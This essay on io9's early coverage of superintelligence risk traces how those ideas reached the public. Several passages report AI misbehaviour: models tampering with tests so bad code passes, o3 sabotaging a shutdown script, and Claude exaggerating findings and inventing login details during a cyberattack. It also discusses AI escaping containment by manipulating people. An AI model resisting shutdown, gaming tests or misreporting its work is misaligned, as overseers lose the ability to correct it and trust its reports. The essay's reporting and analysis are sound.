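Dvorsky asked Muehlhauser about people who think that anything so smart would also be good. Muehlhauser answered that a system's abilities are roughly independent of its goals. You can build a very smart system to raise Shell's share price, filter spam or make paperclips, and if it gets smarter, it just gets better at doing that. He allowed for some exceptions, but didn't want to stake the planet on them.

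This answers the question well, but it only shows that a superintelligence could have bad goals. To show that it probably would, you need a reason to think its builders will get the goals wrong. MIRI's main reason was that a machine would take its instructions literally. If you told it to maximise human happiness, it might rewire people so that they were happiest sitting quietly in jars.

That reason hasn't held up well. Language models are good at working out what people mean by a vague request. The trouble now comes more from training, which rewards whatever developers can measure. A model being trained to write software may learn to tamper with the tests so that bad code passes, even if it can explain that nobody wanted this. Developers can therefore still give a model the wrong goals, even when it understands what they want.

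Muehlhauser thought isolating an AI from the internet was only a partial answer. One careful team might do it, but the next five might not, and whoever let their AI out would find it much more useful. They might make billions by having it trade stocks, for example. Isolation also requires people to outwit something smarter than they are, which might manipulate them or escape in a way nobody had thought of. He still thought the method was worth studying. His first point has turned out to be right. Companies connected their models to the internet and gave them tools because people wanted to use them that way.

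He also didn't want to give a superintelligence today's human values, just as he shuddered to think what would have happened if the ancient Greeks had built one and taught it their most progressive morals. He preferred "indirect normativity", in which programmers give the machine a process for learning what values it ought to have, instead of a list of values. The proposals were abstract, and he admitted that MIRI's mathematical models of how an AI might keep its goals while rewriting itself were "very far from how a real AI would work".

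Developers today do let models learn values instead of writing them all down, often by training a model on people's ratings of its answers. But this teaches the model what people currently approve of, which Muehlhauser hoped to avoid.

As far as Muehlhauser knew, only MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were then paying researchers to work full time on controlling superintelligence. AI companies, universities and governments now employ people to work on it, though the Oxford institute closed in 2024. Muehlhauser was "pretty pessimistic". He thought the problem looked much harder than global warming or the risks of synthetic biology, and that civilisation wasn't becoming competent quickly enough to solve it in time. The increase in researchers is a reason to be less pessimistic than he was, but their methods are still unreliable, and nobody is planning on having 50 years to solve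 the problem.

### Asimov's laws

Many readers of a science fiction site would already have thought of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as a solution. Under these laws, a robot may not harm a human, must obey humans unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two laws. In *Why Asimov's Three Laws Of Robotics Can't Protect Us*, Dvorsky asked Goertzel and Louie Helm, MIRI's deputy director, whether the laws would work, and both said no. Goertzel pointed out that Asimov wrote them to fail in interesting ways, and that the meaning of terms like "harm" depends on who interprets them.

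Helm went further and dismissed all rule-based ethics, comparing the philosophers who defend it to supporters of intelligent design. This was silly, because rule-based ethics is one of the main positions in moral philosophy. Readers couldn't have learned that from the article.

Goertzel and Helm disagreed about what to do instead, though Dvorsky wrote that they were "on the same page." Helm wanted much more theory before anyone tried to engineer a solution. Goertzel wanted to build primitive AGIs and learn from experimenting on them, and asked whether the cavemen who invented language had waited for a formal theory of it. AI companies have since done roughly what Goertzel recommended. Some also train their models on written principles, which he thought could be useful as a rough guide but not as the core of a machine's ethics.

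The blogger Rad Geek argued in *Robot in Czech* that the loopholes are the smallest problem with the laws, because laws that worked perfectly would create a race of intelligent slaves. Dvorsky had also asked about this, and Helm answered that developers should avoid making conscious machines.

### The worm, the crash and Toronto

io9's *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?*, from early 2013, is about the period before any superintelligence. Its writer argued that narrow AI, which is good at one thing and has no common sense, could do terrible damage as people handed it more control. It might knock out the power grid or cause a global economic collapse. The case rests on three examples, and some of the facts are wrong.

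The first is the Morris worm, a program that Cornell student Robert Morris released onto the internet in 1988 and that copied itself out of control. io9 put the cost at $10,000 to $100,000. The congressional auditor GAO (1989) found no official total but cited a Harvard researcher's estimate of $100,000 to $10 million. Lawrence Livermore laboratory alone put its losses at $100,000. io9's range would be more plausible for a single site, since eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* gives clean-up costs of $200 to $53,000 per site, from court documents.

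io9 presented the worm as an attempt to measure the internet that went wrong, with the moral that accidents happen "despite our best intentions". Morris's intentions weren't that good. According to the FBI's account, *The Morris Worm*, he designed the program to spread secretly and released it through a hacked computer at MIT to cover his tracks. The speed was the accident.

The second example is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, which io9 misdated to May 5. io9 also wrote that the Dow Jones index lost over 1,000 points in about five minutes. Schapiro (2010), the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), put the fall in those five minutes at 573 points in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*. The index had already been dropping all day, and at its lowest it was 9.16%, or just under 1,000 points, below the previous close. It then regained 543 points in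 about a minute and a half.

io9 was right that automated trading made things worse, but left out what set it off. The Associated Press reported the official finding that one firm had run a computerised selling program in a market that was already under stress. This would have helped io9's argument, since it shows a simple program doing a lot of harm because of when somebody chose to run it.

The third is Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, which answered "What is Toronto?" when the category was U.S. cities. io9 took this as proof that when AI fails, it fails badly, and warned that we won't always know when such systems are wrong. The warning is sound, but Watson is a poor example because it put five question marks after its answer and bet only $947, which showed viewers that it had low confidence. Language models are a better example because they often give wrong answers with no sign that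 they might be wrong.

io9 expected a narrow-AI disaster to be containable, "but just barely". The two real accidents seem to support this, as experts removed the worm from most sites within days and the market recovered within minutes. But this was partly luck. GAO's experts said that a slightly different worm could have erased files or gone unnoticed for weeks while it changed them. A system doesn't need to improve itself to do something irreversible. By the time of his debate with Naam in 2014, Dvorsky was arguing that specialised systems could be dangerous enough to outperform humans across many areas, which makes it much less obvious that anyone could contain them.

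Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* makes the current version of this argument. It notes that AI progress has been "jagged", with models far better than people at some things and far worse at others, and predicts that the first society-wide harms will come from a system that is superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. io9 held a similar view but imagined machines built for one job, whereas today the same model that writes someone's emails may also be good at breaking into computers.

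io9 thought the first true AI catastrophe was "still several decades off", though it allowed that the danger might arrive before the 2040s. On cyberattacks, at least, the abilities it worried about came early. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed the Chinese state was sponsoring had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few of them. By Anthropic's estimate the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. It also exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made up login details, so the hackers had to check its results.

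## How far did io9's coverage travel, and what became of it?

By 2014 io9 had millions of readers a month, but nobody seems to have published how many of them opened an article about the singularity. Copies of these articles and replies to them appeared elsewhere, often in places where people were already arguing about the subject. Then a philosopher's book, a few famous men and a widely shared blog essay brought the same ideas to a far larger public.

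### How many people read it

io9 doubled its traffic in the year to October 2009, according to The Next Web's *Gawker Media Does 394 Million Page Views In October* (2009). By June 2010 Gawker Media was telling advertisers that the site had 2.2 million unique visitors a month, which made it the fifth largest of the company's eight sites. Gizmodo, the largest, had 6.1 million. The same sales pitch described io9's readers as 80% male and mostly under 35, and 65% of them had finished college.

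Tubefilter (2012) gave the same 2.2 million almost two years later, in a story about io9's new web series. The site may have stopped growing, but it's at least as likely that somebody reused an old number. In January 2014, Locus's biographical note on Newitz put the readership at over 5 million. That spring, in the second manifesto on io9, Newitz announced that the site had passed 10 million American readers in a month for the first time, and had 15 million worldwide. The audience probably didn't triple in a few months, so the biographical note may have been out of date. Fortune (2015) reported that Gawker as a whole had more than 100 million visitors a month by the time it reorganised in 2015.

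The public figures don't show, even roughly, how many people read a given article about superintelligence. A "unique visitor" is roughly one browser on one device, so a person with a laptop and a phone can count twice. Someone who came once for a *Game of Thrones* recap also counts as much as someone who read all of Dvorsky's articles. If one in a hundred of those 15 million visitors opened the article, it had 150,000 readers, but only 15,000 if one in a thousand did.

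Gawker would have known how io9's articles on these subjects performed, because it tracked every story and displayed the results on what it called the Big Board. In *Memo to Gawker Media staff*, Denton (2010) went through the previous month's hits site by site. He included an io9 explainer about mass extinction, commenting that "everybody loves learning about the end of the world". That suggests an appetite for articles about machines wiping us out, though it doesn't show that anyone read them.

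The memo also gives a reason to think that io9 reached people who were new to the idea. Denton wrote that the company had started paying more attention to new readers instead of pandering to its regulars, and that Google had long been the main source of new readers. A backgrounder called *What Is The Singularity And Will You Live To See It?* is well suited to attracting them, since its title is nearly what a curious person would type into a search engine, though only someone who had already heard the word would search for it.

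### Who passed it on

Gizmodo's Australian edition ran at least two of Dvorsky's articles, the list of myths and the one on self-improving AI. This is the clearest case of the coverage reaching a new general audience, because people went to Gizmodo to read about gadgets.

Most of the other traces of io9's coverage come from people who were already interested in the subject. The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, posted the opening paragraphs of the self-improvement article on its blog as *How Artificial Superintelligence Will Give Birth To Itself*. Its readers needed little introduction to the subject, and the text of the post doesn't name io9. Goertzel had been working on AGI for years when he answered the article on mind uploading point by point. Carrico, who attacked the site's futurism, was a longtime opponent of futurists. The bloggers who discussed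 Newitz's essay already had their own opinions about the singularity.

The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, included an io9 article in a list of media coverage, but the article is about self-replicating spacecraft taking over the galaxy.

A thread on MetaFilter, a long-running link-sharing and discussion site, gives some idea of how a general audience reacted to the arguments. Members discussed Barrat's book there in December 2013, in *Our Final Invention* (2013), but the article that started the discussion came from RealClearTechnology, and nobody mentioned io9. One of the first replies asked how many years artificial intelligence had been "only thirty years away", and 28 people marked it as a favourite. Another member asked why a superintelligent computer would care about surviving at all. Somebody else gave the standard answer, that a machine with almost any goal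 has to keep existing to achieve it. At least one member therefore knew the argument well, but it's unclear where they had learned it.

The following September, members discussed Bostrom's new book in *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014). By then many other outlets were covering the dangers of AI. The opening post collects an excerpt in Slate and coverage from Reason, the Chronicle of Higher Education, the Economist, CNN, the Financial Times, the Guardian and the Telegraph, but nothing from io9.

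### The competition

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014, made much the same case that io9 had been passing on from MIRI, but at book length and with the standing of an Oxford professor. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter that August and said AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Muehlhauser (2014) noted in *MIRI's November Newsletter* that Musk had been talking about the risk "quite a bit lately" and had joined the advisory boards of two organisations working on it. In December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

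In January 2015 Tim Urban published a two-part essay, illustrated with stick figures, that explained the subject from scratch on his blog Wait But Why. It was the closest match to io9's explainers in tone and purpose, and it spread widely. The culture blog Boing Boing, whose readers probably overlapped with io9's, discussed it in *“The Road to Superintelligence,” meaty long-read on future of artificial intelligence*. One commenter told futurists to read up on S-curves, arguing that nearly every exponential trend runs into a natural limit. Naam had made a similar objection on io9 the year before.

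The researchers were changing their minds too. The same month, the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark had helped found, invited about 80 AI researchers, executives and other experts to a conference in Puerto Rico. Vinge attended, 32 years after his essay in *Omni*. According to the institute's *2015 a year in review*, relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety beforehand, and by the end almost everybody present had signed an open letter calling for research on it. Thousands more signed later, including Musk and Hawking. This is the institute's account of its own event, but Musk did then give $10 million for research grants.

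MIRI had supplied many of io9's arguments, so it would have had good reason to notice if the site had changed the debate. Yet in *An Astounding Year* (2015), MIRI wrote that in mid-2014 long-term questions about smarter-than-human AI were "simply not a part of mainstream discussions" of AI's effects on society. By then io9 had published its interview with Muehlhauser and several of its other warnings. MIRI called the Puerto Rico conference the turning point, and said that Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman now cited Bostrom's book. It also gave some credit to early discussions "on blogs", but it was thanking long-time supporters, so it probably meant the blogs where those supporters had argued with each other.

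Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* gives much the same account of how the subject went mainstream: *Superintelligence*, Musk, Hawking and the film *Ex Machina* in 2014, then the open letter, the conference, Wait But Why and the founding of OpenAI in 2015.

This doesn't prove that io9 had no effect. Many people can learn something from a site without experts noticing, and io9 published its warning about a first AI catastrophe more than a year before Bostrom's book. But what is known isn't enough to isolate the site's effect on opinion. Someone who was worried about superintelligence by the end of 2015 might have read Dvorsky in 2013, an excerpt from Bostrom in 2014 and Urban in 2015. All three drew on the same small group of thinkers in Oxford and California and made much the same argument, so even that reader might not remember which one was convincing.

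A survey could have helped, if somebody had asked both io9's readers and similar people who didn't read the site what they thought of AI, before and after the articles came out. The comparison group matters because io9's readers were mostly young, male and fond of science fiction, and might well have worried more about AI than other people did even if the site had never existed. Without such a survey, the most reasonable guess is that io9 gave a fair number of people their first proper explanation of the intelligence explosion, and that the public argument would have gone much the same way if io9 hadn't covered it.

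### Dvorsky's second list of myths

Dvorsky kept writing about AI after io9 became part of Gizmodo. In March 2016, while Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo was playing the Go champion Lee Sedol, he published *Everything You Know About Artificial Intelligence is Wrong* in Gizmodo. The article lists ten myths, some from his earlier list of seven. He again rejected the claims that human-level AI is impossible, that it must be conscious and that a superintelligence would be kind.

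The new list is calmer than the old one, which called doubters "denialists". It includes "We will be destroyed by artificial superintelligence" among the myths, on the grounds that nobody can be sure what form AI will take. Dvorsky hardly used the word "singularity", which he had told Naam it was time to retire. He also left out recursive self-improvement and didn't explain what an intelligence explosion is, which is odd because he had once complained that Kurzweil's followers forgot about it.

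Dvorsky had a better argument this time that human-level AI is possible. Instead of relying on Moore's law, he argued that brains are machines that obey the laws of physics, so another machine could in principle do whatever they do. This is a good answer to people who say human-level AI can never happen, but it doesn't help predict when it might, and Dvorsky accepted that estimates ranged from a couple of decades to centuries.

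He also used a wider range of sources. He interviewed Murray Shanahan, a roboticist at Imperial College London, Stuart Armstrong and Peter McIntyre of the Future of Humanity Institute, and his old source James Miller. He included a critic too, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, who thought most doomsday stories were incoherent. Loosemore argued that the AI in those stories knows that destroying humanity is the result of a design glitch, but feels compelled to do it anyway. A machine that reasoned so badly, he said, would have made similar mistakes all along and would be too stupid to be dangerous.

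McIntyre replied that a superintelligence would know exactly what we meant. People know that mice want food and shelter, and they still set traps. An AI could likewise know what we want and "still be indifferent to that". This answers Loosemore's objection, because an AI that doesn't share our goals isn't contradicting itself when it ignores them. McIntyre's argument has held up better than MIRI's older one about machines that take orders literally.

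McIntyre added that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off. In 2025 Palisade Research, a Californian group that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down partway through a set of maths problems. It isn't clear that the model did so for the reason McIntyre gave, as it may simply have learned in training to finish its work.

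Some of the article has aged badly. Dvorsky wrote that computers already matched people at conversation, which they plainly did not in 2016. He called researchers at Georgia Tech naive for suggesting that an AI could learn human values and social conventions from simple stories. Language models have since learned a great deal about both from text that included stories. Dvorsky could fairly reply that knowing people's values isn't the same as sharing them, which was McIntyre's point about the mice. But he had thought that even learning them would be "far more complicated than that".

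### Machines on the staff

Dvorsky stayed at Gizmodo, though by the early 2020s he was writing much more about rockets than about AI.

In July 2023 G/O Media, which then owned io9, published an AI-written guide to the *Star Wars* films and shows under the byline "Gizmodo Bot". The guide got the chronological order wrong. James Whitbrook, io9's deputy editor, said that nobody on his staff had been involved and sent the company a list of 18 corrections and complaints, the Washington Post reported that week.

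Gizmodo's daily newsletter, *The AI Brief*, has "Made by humans" in its subtitle. Gizmodo announced it on October 22, 2026, promising a five-minute read every weekday morning, with bad jokes and the occasional pop culture reference. The tone sounds rather like the old io9's, but the staff also promised no "grand manifestos", of which io9 had published two. Gizmodo now presents AI as daily news, alongside phone reviews, instead of as a forecast about the middle of the century.

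### The catastrophe that wasn't needed

Dvorsky had predicted that the threat from AI would probably enter public debate only after the first AI catastrophe. This was reasonable, since governments often tighten the rules on aircraft or medicines after people have died. Instead, a book and some famous readers set off the wave of attention in 2014 and 2015, and the much bigger wave that followed began with a popular product.

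OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months anybody with an internet connection could see what a language model could do. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, this time asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Later that month he and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Good and Turing had broken codes.

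MIRI (2024) also credited developments like ChatGPT, which seemed to have changed what many groups were willing to discuss, and reported much more talk of extinction. This did not make the institute more hopeful, and it still thought research on controlling AI was very unlikely to move fast enough.
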